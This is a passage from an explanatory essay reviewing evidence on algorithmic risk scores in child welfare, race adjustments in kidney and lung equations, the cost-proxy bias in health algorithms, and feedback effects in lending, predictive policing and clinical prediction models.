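Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) answers that staff are always free to treat the score as one part of a wider judgement, and that one aim is to reduce intrusive investigations of families where maltreatment is unlikely. Erin Dalton, the department's director, says in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The investigators who recommend removals never see the score.

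This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a computer decides which families to investigate. It is less convincing for the highest scores, where the default limits discretion and seems to produce much of the effect. It also does not help a parent who wants to see the score and correct it.

### Teams that rarely changed their minds

Other evidence suggests that scores often make little difference. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, a random subset of which came with a score.

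Caseworkers considered very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or lacked information about the family's situation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score, but they also found no principled opposition to the tool.

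These transcripts may be compatible with the Colorado trial, despite seeming to contradict it, because the teams in that trial did not follow the score closely either. A score can prompt someone to ask who has custody, and the answer can change the decision without anyone saying that the score changed their mind. Eiermann and colleagues would not have counted such a case. However, the larger trial in Douglas County also found only modest effects. Grimon and Mills note that it had too little statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic.

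Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found small effects in a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, only morning teams could see the score. Teams that could see it screened in fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining families to a less intrusive assessment. They did not treat high-risk reports differently, and the effects faded. For the period before the tool was introduced, the records do not reliably show which teams met in the morning, so the researchers could not check whether morning and afternoon decisions had been following the same trend.

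### Why do these results look better than those from courts?

Judges also responded to risk scores, but none of the court studies found a clear fall in crime. Worker discretion probably does not explain the difference from child protection, because judges had it too. In both settings, comparisons with a tool acting alone gave no clear reason to remove the human. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite earlier research in Allegheny County, which found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault made it display wrong scores, so their discretion caught some errors.

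How people use their discretion may matter more. The Colorado teams discussed each case together, whereas one judicial officer usually sets bail. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams narrowed some gaps more. But team size did not vary randomly from day to day, and they could not compare teams with individuals in their trial. They cite earlier studies, including one on predicting reoffending, in which groups with AI support tended to make better or fairer decisions than individuals.

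Another possible explanation is that the score and the staff drew on different information. The Colorado tool summarized hundreds of facts about a family's past, while the team knew what the caller had just said. Dane County's tool summarizes only a few facts, which a court official can read in a moment. Researchers have partly tested this explanation. The changes in the teams' notes and the larger gains in complicated cases both fit it, but researchers made those comparisons after the fact. A direct test would give some teams a short written history and others a score.

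Bail decisions and child-protection investigations also differ in how much they can change. In Dane County, perhaps only 5% of defendants would behave differently because of bail, so better bail decisions could not have prevented much misconduct. A child-protection investigation can uncover an injury, bring services or remove a child from danger. The Colorado results make sense only if investigations prevent a good deal of harm, but none of these studies measured that effect directly. Rittenhouse is now studying it by comparing families just above and just below Allegheny County's high-risk cut-off.

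Default recommendations changed decisions in both Kentucky and Allegheny County, but they widened the racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed it in Allegheny County. Kentucky's default was leniency, and courts with more white defendants followed it more closely. Allegheny County's default was to investigate children with the highest scores, a group in which staff had more often decided against investigating white children. Each result fits the local pattern of decisions, so the same default could widen the gap in one county and narrow it in another. No trial has randomized the default separately from the score.

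Measurement and chance may also explain part of the contrast with courts. The Colorado trial was about the size of the one in Dane County, and its main result was only just statistically significant. That result came from hospital records, whereas court studies usually rely on arrests and missed court dates, which the justice system records itself. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at the agency's own records of repeat reports and removals, they would have found no clear benefit either.

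## What follows when a medical tool is changed to make it fairer?

Hospitals have relied on scores and formulas for decades, so they often have to decide whether to change a tool they already use. Researchers can study such a change in the same way as the introduction of a new tool, with Z = 0 for the old formula and Z = 1 for the new one. A new formula usually affects a patient's care only if it moves the patient's score across a cut-off and someone then acts differently.

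### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score on one widely used tool. The tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care, so the tool gave them lower scores than their health warranted.

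Suppose full treatment for two equally sick patients would cost $10,000 a year each. One gets all of it, and the other can get only 70%, so their recorded costs are $10,000 and $7,000. A programme that takes everyone with predicted costs of at least $9,000 would take the first patient and leave out the second. To qualify, the second patient would have to be sick enough to need about $12,900 of care. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the second patient's care does cost $7,000.

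Black patients made up 17.7% of the people whose scores were high enough for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would be 46.5% if Black and white patients were equally sick at the cut-off. They also trained their own models, in which predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost produced a smaller increase, raising the Black share of the top 3% of scores from 14.1% to 26.7%.

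These figures describe who would be selected. The study did not follow patients under a new score, so it did not measure any effect on their health. Choosing sicker patients is also a form of the risk rule, and the extra help might benefit some of them more than others.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Researchers in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black study participants and attributed this to greater muscle mass. Two widely used equations therefore multiplied the estimated GFR (eGFR) of Black patients by 1.210 or 1.159. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls the muscle-mass explanation a misconception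 and a stereotype.

For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 version of one equation, CKD-EPI, and its 2021 replacement are

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

In the United States, adults can start to build up waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or once they start dialysis. For a 55-year-old man, the equations give these results:

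| Creatinine | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| 3.3 | 23.1 | 19.9 | 21.2 |

A Black man with a creatinine level of 3.5 meets the cut-off under the new equation but not the old one. If his eGFR were falling by 3 points a year, the old equation would have delayed him by six months. A non-Black man with a level of 3.3 meets the cut-off only under the old equation.

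In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) cite tests in which the new equation underestimated measured kidney function for Black patients and overestimated it for others. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) found that common older estimates also matched direct measurements poorly in 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. These patients' estimated filtration rates fell below 20 mL/min/1.73 m² sooner when the race coefficient was left out.

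### Did the new equation change care?

Stanford Health Care switched to the 2021 equation in December 2021, and Cusick and colleagues studied what followed in the records of 547,194 patients. Estimates for Black patients fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their results moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease. For other patients, estimates rose by 5%, and 12% of results moved to a less severe stage.

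Referrals to kidney specialists did not change measurably after the switch. Cusick and colleagues compared trends before and after it, and estimated 34 referrals a quarter per 10,000 Black patients with the new equation and 38 without it. Specialist visits were almost identical, at 188 with the new equation and 189 without it. Only 5% of the patients were Black, so the interval for the change in referrals is wide, from a fall of 43% to a rise of 23%.

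A small effect would not be surprising, because most of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, and doctors also consider other test results and conditions such as diabetes when deciding whom to refer. Specialists were short of time too. The median wait for an appointment after a referral grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023.

Kidney transplants depend more directly on eGFR, the estimate of kidney function. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes two changes by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list. From July 27, 2022, hospitals could no longer use a race-based eGFR for the list. From January 5, 2023, they also had to identify Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and apply to restore their waiting time.

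For just over five months, only the first rule applied. *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, covers nearly the same period. It reports that new listings of Black candidates barely changed, from 6,605 before the rule to 6,629 after it, and that transplants showed no large change.

This is the best available evidence on the equation rule alone, but it may understate the effect. Some hospitals, including Stanford, had already switched equations, so the "before" figures include some patients with race-free estimates. Six months is also too short to see most of the effect on transplants, because a patient who joins the list earlier may still wait years for a kidney.

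Longer comparisons combine the effects of the two rules. These figures, from Li (2024), *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compare the periods before and after July 27, 2022. The chance of a transplant is calculated from one year of new listings on each side of that date, and the other rows cover two years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of new listings | 29.3% | 30.1% |
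| Black candidates listed before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Transplants to Black patients | 13,993 | 16,488 |
| Transplants to all other patients | 35,303 | 38,133 |
| Chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year, Black candidates | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| The same, white candidates | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| The same, Asian candidates | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| Deaths per 100 years of waiting, Black candidates | 5.14 | 4.27 |
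| The same, white candidates | 6.35 | 5.17 |

Transplants rose by 18% for Black patients and 8% for everyone else. Li concludes that the results are largely what the policy intended, but warns that the second rule overlaps with the "after" period. Not every improvement can be credited to the rules, because the chance of a transplant within a year rose as much for Asian candidates as for Black candidates, and death rates fell in every group.

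### Giving back waiting time

The second rule had a clearer effect. A hospital has to show that, on some past date, a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the old equation but would have been 20 or lower without the race adjustment. The network then counts waiting time from that date, which moves the candidate up the list.

Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates regained waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. Transplants to Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly (−1.8 to 0.7).

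Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, also found that the rate of deceased-donor transplants rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. The policy seems to have changed who received kidneys, but researchers have not yet shown that it reduced deaths.

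Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list moves others down. The study had about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for the others. A loss of that size is slightly outside the interval for other candidates, but a smaller loss is well inside it. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy did not reduce transplants for other groups, but these estimates can't establish that. Even if the policy did reduce them, someone could argue that the other candidates had been ahead in the queue only because of the old equation.

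After the initial gain, transplant rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, both for Black candidates and for others. Garimella attributes the levelling-off to the fact that the policy made up for past disadvantage. The new equation can still help Black patients qualify earlier in future, but that effect will appear more slowly.

The correction also missed some patients whom the old equation had delayed. At one hospital, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients, of whom 109 got waiting time back and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction, according to research by Jesse Schold described in *Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). The share varied between hospitals. Schold suggests that patients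 with better access to care probably had more old test results, so a policy that narrowed the gap between races may have favoured the better-off among the patients it was meant to help.

Unlike the new equation, the remedy also depends on race. Only candidates registered as Black can regain waiting time, because the old equation had raised only their estimates. A rule that ignored race could have prevented new errors, but it could not have identified the people already delayed by the old ones.

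### One lung test, several decisions

A lower estimate of kidney function usually gives patients earlier access to treatment, but a lower result on a lung test can help or harm a patient, depending on who uses the result.

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and doctors compare the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many spirometers also "corrected" for race by lowering the expected value for Black patients. Brown University's *Spirometry* (2013) describes a review led by Lundy Braun, which found that the underlying research rarely defined race or considered it carefully. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of…* promotes a replacement, GLI Global, that uses the same standard for people of every race.

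Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.8 litres. The old equation expects 3.4 litres, so his result is 82% of the expected value. The new one expects 3.7 litres, so his result is 76%. If three institutions all use a cut-off of 80%, the change affects him in three ways:

| Decision | Old equation (82%) | New equation (76%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability payment for lung disease | Refused | Paid |
| Job as a firefighter | Eligible | Ineligible |
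| Surgery to remove part of a lung | Offered | Refused as too risky |

A retired miner with this result would gain from the new equation, while a young firefighter would lose his job. Averaging the effect across Black patients would hide this difference. For white patients, the changes tend to go the other way because the shared standard sets a lower expected result for them than the old one did.

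In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated that race-neutral equations could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. Race-neutral and race-adjusted equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. The payment estimates are projections from existing data and do not show what doctors or employers did after a switch.

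Refusing surgery could protect or harm the man in the example, depending on how he would do with and without the operation. It protects him if the old equation had hidden a serious danger, but may take away his best chance of surviving cancer if he would have recovered well. His lungs are the same under both equations, so a hospital that adopts the new one should check whether its old cut-off for surgery still makes sense. The right cut-off for surgery may differ from the right one for a disability payment.

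### Should clinical formulas include race?

People who want to remove race from these formulas argue that it is a poor substitute for the facts that matter to a patient's health. Two people who identify as Black may differ widely in ancestry, muscle mass and exposure to pollution. In response to concerns that removing race makes the formulas less precise, the Digital Medicine Society recommends that doctors use relevant facts about each patient instead of broad racial categories. The California Health Care Foundation adds that race-based tools can delay diagnosis and restrict access to treatment, and persist partly because no single body is responsible for them.

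Race is also hard to record consistently. Poff reports that when the transplant network considered requiring hospitals to document how they confirm a candidate's race, some commenters warned against excluding multi-ethnic candidates.

Others doubt that removal will achieve much. A doctor quoted in Physician's Weekly notes that Black people have a 7.6% lifetime risk of kidney failure, compared with 1.7% for non-Hispanic white people, and expects the new equation to make no material difference to such inequities. The Stanford results are consistent with this view, but the transplant results show that correcting past estimates can change who receives a kidney.

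Removing race from a model can also make its predictions worse for the group that reformers want to help. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, studied colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults. A recorded family history of cancer predicted the disease better for white participants than for Black participants, whose family histories are less reliably documented. A model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

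An invented example shows why. In each of two equally large groups, 30 of every 100 people have a family history of a cancer. Their risk is 12%, and everyone else's is 4%. The records list all 30 people in the white group but only 10 in the Black group. Among the other 90 Black patients, 20 have an unrecorded family history, so the average risk is

(20 × 12% + 70 × 4%) / 90 = 5.8%.

White patients with no recorded history have a risk of 4%. A model that leaves out race estimates a risk of 5% for both Black and white patients with no recorded history. If doctors offer screening at a risk of 5.5% or higher, they would screen these Black patients only if the model included race.

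In this example, the model uses race because it indicates how reliable a blank family history is, not because race causes cancer. The adjustment is still crude, because it also raises the risk estimate for a Black patient who has correctly reported no family history. Taking a more careful family history from every patient would be better, but until a hospital does that, removing race from the model could leave some people without screening they need.

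The kidney coefficient and the cancer adjustment therefore call for different answers. The first raised estimates of kidney function and delayed access to transplants, while the second could increase access to screening. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a heart disease calculator that gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Whether removing race would help those patients depends on whether the extra statins prevent enough heart attacks to justify their side effects.

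KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more hospitals and medical specialties are giving up tools that use race. In the Philadelphia area, a coalition of health systems has removed race from its tools for kidney function, lung function, anaemia in pregnancy and vaginal birth after a caesarean, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that even the 2021 kidney equation has spread unevenly.

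For kidneys, better measurement could make much of the dispute unnecessary. A second blood test measures cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle mass than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equations, found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate than one using creatinine alone, and that its errors differed less between Black patients and others. In a 2023 survey cited in *2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations*, 65.8% of laboratories had adopted the creatinine equation, but only 7.3% the combined one.

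## What happens over time, as decisions change people and data?

Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and makes the next loan easier to get, while defaulting makes it harder. A decision tool can therefore change the people it will score in future, as well as the records its developers use to update it.

### When a loan harms the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of lending. In their main example, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change is

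75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15.

If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repayment earns, the bank profits only from applicants who are more than 80% likely to repay. This threshold is higher than the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds, so in this model a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score, though it does refuse some people whom a loan would help.

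A rule requiring equal approval rates can lead a bank to lend to riskier applicants in the disadvantaged group. Suppose this group has 100 applicants, of whom 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 50% chance. The bank approves applicants in order, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's score |
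|---|---|
| 10% (the most profitable choice) | +5.25 |
| 30% | +6.75 |
| 60% | +2.25 |
| 66% | 0 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

Equal approval rates could raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the rate the bank chooses for everyone. The risk of harm is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small. Most of the bank's profit then comes from the other group, so the bank keeps that group's approval rate near its most profitable level and raises the small group's rate to match.

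Liu, Dean and colleagues tested lending rules on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal approval rates across groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned. It did not when a default cost ten times as much, because the bank was more cautious with everyone. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower scores in either case, although they prove that this rule can also do harm in some populations.

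The scores and repayment rates were real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss were assumptions. The bank's estimates may also be wrong. If the 30 people rated at 60% would repay 70% of the time, lending to them would raise their average score, and a high approval rate would be less risky for the group.

Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead choose the approval rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that rate would be 30% if the bank could afford it. The bank would need a good estimate of how loans change scores, but not a causal diagram of everything that race affects.

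### When a fairer rule costs less later

A fairer rule may also turn out to be better for the bank. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) imagine a bank that uses its old records to compare lending rules that give different weights to fairness. The fairer rules look more expensive in those records. But after the bank adopts a rule, applicants return with new scores, and the bank applies the rule to them again.

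Let the drift of a rule be its cost to the bank among these returning applicants minus its cost on the old records. Among the returning applicants, the fairer rule costs the bank no more than the other rule if

drift of the less fair rule − drift of the fairer rule ≥ extra cost of the fairer rule on the old records.

If it also remains fairer, the bank and the applicants would both have had reason to choose it.

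Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $100 and a default costs it $400. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying is at the break-even point, so approving them gains the bank nothing today. But suppose repaying would raise their chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. That second loan has an expected profit of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400, or $50. Since the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, approving it adds $40 in expected later profit. If they default, the bank refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. The bank can therefore gain later by approving people slightly below its break-even point.

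Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The bank should give fairness more than a token weight if approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them less costly to the bank, on average, than rejecting them would. This condition is enough when fairness means reducing rejections in the group with the most rejections. If fairness means closing the gap in rejection rates, the bank may also reject more people from the advantaged group. Its gains from disadvantaged applicants must outweigh the losses from those extra rejections, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

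They tested this by simulating 500,000 applicants from the 2003 credit data. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. When repayment added 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, was worse than some higher weight. At 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When repayment added 150 points, the same was true of every weight below 0.27. But when the bank tried to close the gap in rejection rates, it rejected profitable white applicants, so its later losses were lowest if it gave fairness no weight.

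The comparison counts the bank's costs only among returning applicants, so a bank that also counted its first-round losses would find fewer cases in which a fairer rule pays for itself. The 50-point penalty for rejection also makes loans look better for borrowers. With the penalty, a loan leaves someone with a higher expected score than a rejection if their chance of repaying is above 44%. Without it, the threshold would be 67%. Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed no penalty, noting that a refused application affects a credit score much less than a default does.

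A rule can also do better on both of these measures without being better for borrowers. In one simulation, credit scores could only fall, and only after a default. Approving more Black applicants led to more defaults, which lowered the applicants' scores. The bank then correctly rejected more of them, so its decisions became more accurate as the applicants became worse off. This apparent gain disappeared when the researchers measured the bank's profit instead of its accuracy.

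### Feedback in predictive policing

Decisions can distort the data even if nobody's behaviour changes. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Residents reported some of the crimes in those records, and officers discovered others because they were there. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated where PredPol, one such product, would send officers to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated rates of drug crime.

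Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why with an urn of coloured balls. The department has one officer and two neighbourhoods:

1. The urn holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back.
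3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the probability that the next ball added is black is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.10), or 52%. Once 60% of the balls are black, this probability is 62%. It is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share tends to grow. In the long run, the officer goes only to B, although patrols in proportion to crime would go there 52% of the time.

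If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols between them depends on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every division is equally likely, so the department may never learn that the rates are equal.

The proposed correction adds a step. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. If s is the share of red balls, the chances of adding each colour on a given day are

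red: s × 0.10 × (1 − s)

black: (1 − s) × 0.11 × s.

The shares cancel, so the department adds red and black balls in the ratio 10 to 11, regardless of what is already in the urn. In practice, a department that sends officers to A 90% of the time would discard 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. It could make this change without access to the software's inner workings.

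Reports from residents reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in neighbourhood A and 30% in neighbourhood B, residents report crimes at these rates, and reported and discovered crimes get equal weight. Neighbourhood A should then get 25% of patrols, but under the uncorrected urn model it gets about 18%.

Ensign and colleagues also used the Oakland data, in which one neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7. Health surveys suggested that drug use was only about 1.6 times as common in the first. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of officers to that neighbourhood. Using only discovered crimes, the uncorrected urn eventually sent all officers there, while the corrected one settled near 61%. The same correction brought the predictions of a simulated PredPol close to the right proportions, though they remained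 noisy.

The correction assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true amount of crime. If people in one neighbourhood are less willing to call the police, the correction may not work. The urn model also leaves out any crimes that patrols prevent. Still, the model shows how a small difference in the records can grow into a large difference in policing. This is one way patrols could produce the racial differences in arrest records that affect tools such as COMPAS.

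### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Since the data depend on which model is in use, they distinguish two ways in which a model can be best. Let risk(θ, θ′) be the average error of model θ′ on the data that arise when model θ is in use. Then

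θ is stable if risk(θ, θ) ≤ risk(θ, θ′) for every model θ′

θ is optimal if risk(θ, θ) ≤ risk(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′.

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

A loan example with the same mathematics as their biased coin shows the difference. At a standard interest rate, half of a bank's borrowers would have a 70% chance of defaulting and the other half a 30% chance. The bank charges people more if their predicted risk is above 50% and less otherwise. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

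The bank first predicts that 70% of the riskier borrowers will default. The higher interest it charges them raises their default rate to 75%. The bank retrains its model and predicts 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 76.7% for the riskier borrowers and 23.3% for the safer ones. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, so the bank sees no reason in its records to change it. But the gap in default rates between the two groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 53, and charging everyone the standard interest rate would bring it back to 40.

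The optimal model is worse for the riskier borrowers. It predicts default rates of 90% and 10%, each ten points more extreme than the actual rates of 80% and 20%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 compared with 0.179), because outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict. Neither definition takes account of what happens to the borrowers.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if small changes in the model change the data only slightly and the error measure is suitably bowl-shaped. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) asks whether predictions are valuable when they match outcomes they helped to produce. In the loan example they are not, at least for the riskier borrowers.

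A tool can also stop meeting group fairness metrics once it is used. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a tool which satisfies equalized odds or calibration across groups in its training data will almost certainly violate that standard once it affects decisions. In the earlier jobseeker example, the tool flagged 70% of the people in each group who would have become long-term unemployed without job training. The job training then prevented more of the flagged cases in the first group, so among the people who did become long-term unemployed, the tool had flagged only 54% in the first group, compared with 68% in the second.

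### When a harmful rule looks accurate

A similar problem can hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

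These invented figures show what happens to the model's accuracy, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
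| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model appears more accurate because it had predicted poor outcomes for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in such cases if the treatment never makes patients worse off and the hospital gives it only to those with the better prognosis.

A model's measured performance can also fall because its use helps patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A hospital uses a model to find the high-risk patients and gives them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might abandon a tool that was working well.

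Calibration is more informative, since a hospital that expected 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours to survive would notice that only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after a hospital adopts it, it has not changed outcomes, either because treatment decisions stayed the same or because they changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. But a loss of calibration does not show whether patients are better or worse off, because predictions of heart attacks would also be wrong if the drug prevented them.

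The hospital might respond by retraining the model on its new records. The model would then correctly predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would keep following its harmful rule of refusing them radiotherapy. The new records would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they would not reveal the hospital's mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. If a hospital denies ECMO to people with a predicted survival of less than 10%, it may exclude patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival rate could then fall, and the hospital might not notice if better machines later made the treatment worthwhile for them.

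The same process can preserve inequality between groups. If doctors have given one group worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for its members. Doctors who then reserve a scarce treatment for patients with a good prognosis will help make those predictions come true.

The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover only a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital treated either everyone or nobody before adopting it. Their simulations suggest that the problem can occur without unusually large treatment effects, but don't show how common it is in real hospitals. The team recommends giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, which would reveal the harm regardless of how the AUC changed.

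### Evidence from real institutions

The results on lending, policing and medicine come from models and simulations, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the lending model, equal approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores. In Hu and Chen's (2018) labour-market model, however, requiring equal selection rates for temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates may not be permanent, because it depends on unequal base rates, which decisions can change.

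Some field studies have followed tools over time, mainly to see whether their effects lasted. The effects on bail and detention in Travis County soon faded, as did part of the reduction in the racial gap in Allegheny County's child-protection screening. A short trial can therefore give the wrong impression of a tool's lasting effect. These studies did not test whether the tools changed the people they later scored.

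To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people through more than one decision. A bank could approve a random selection of applicants just below its cut-off and record their credit scores and repayments over several years. It could then replace the assumed 75-point gain and 150-point loss with measured values. A court could hardly release defendants at random, but where it already assigns cases to judges at random, researchers could compare the later records of defendants who had lenient judges with those of defendants who had strict ones.
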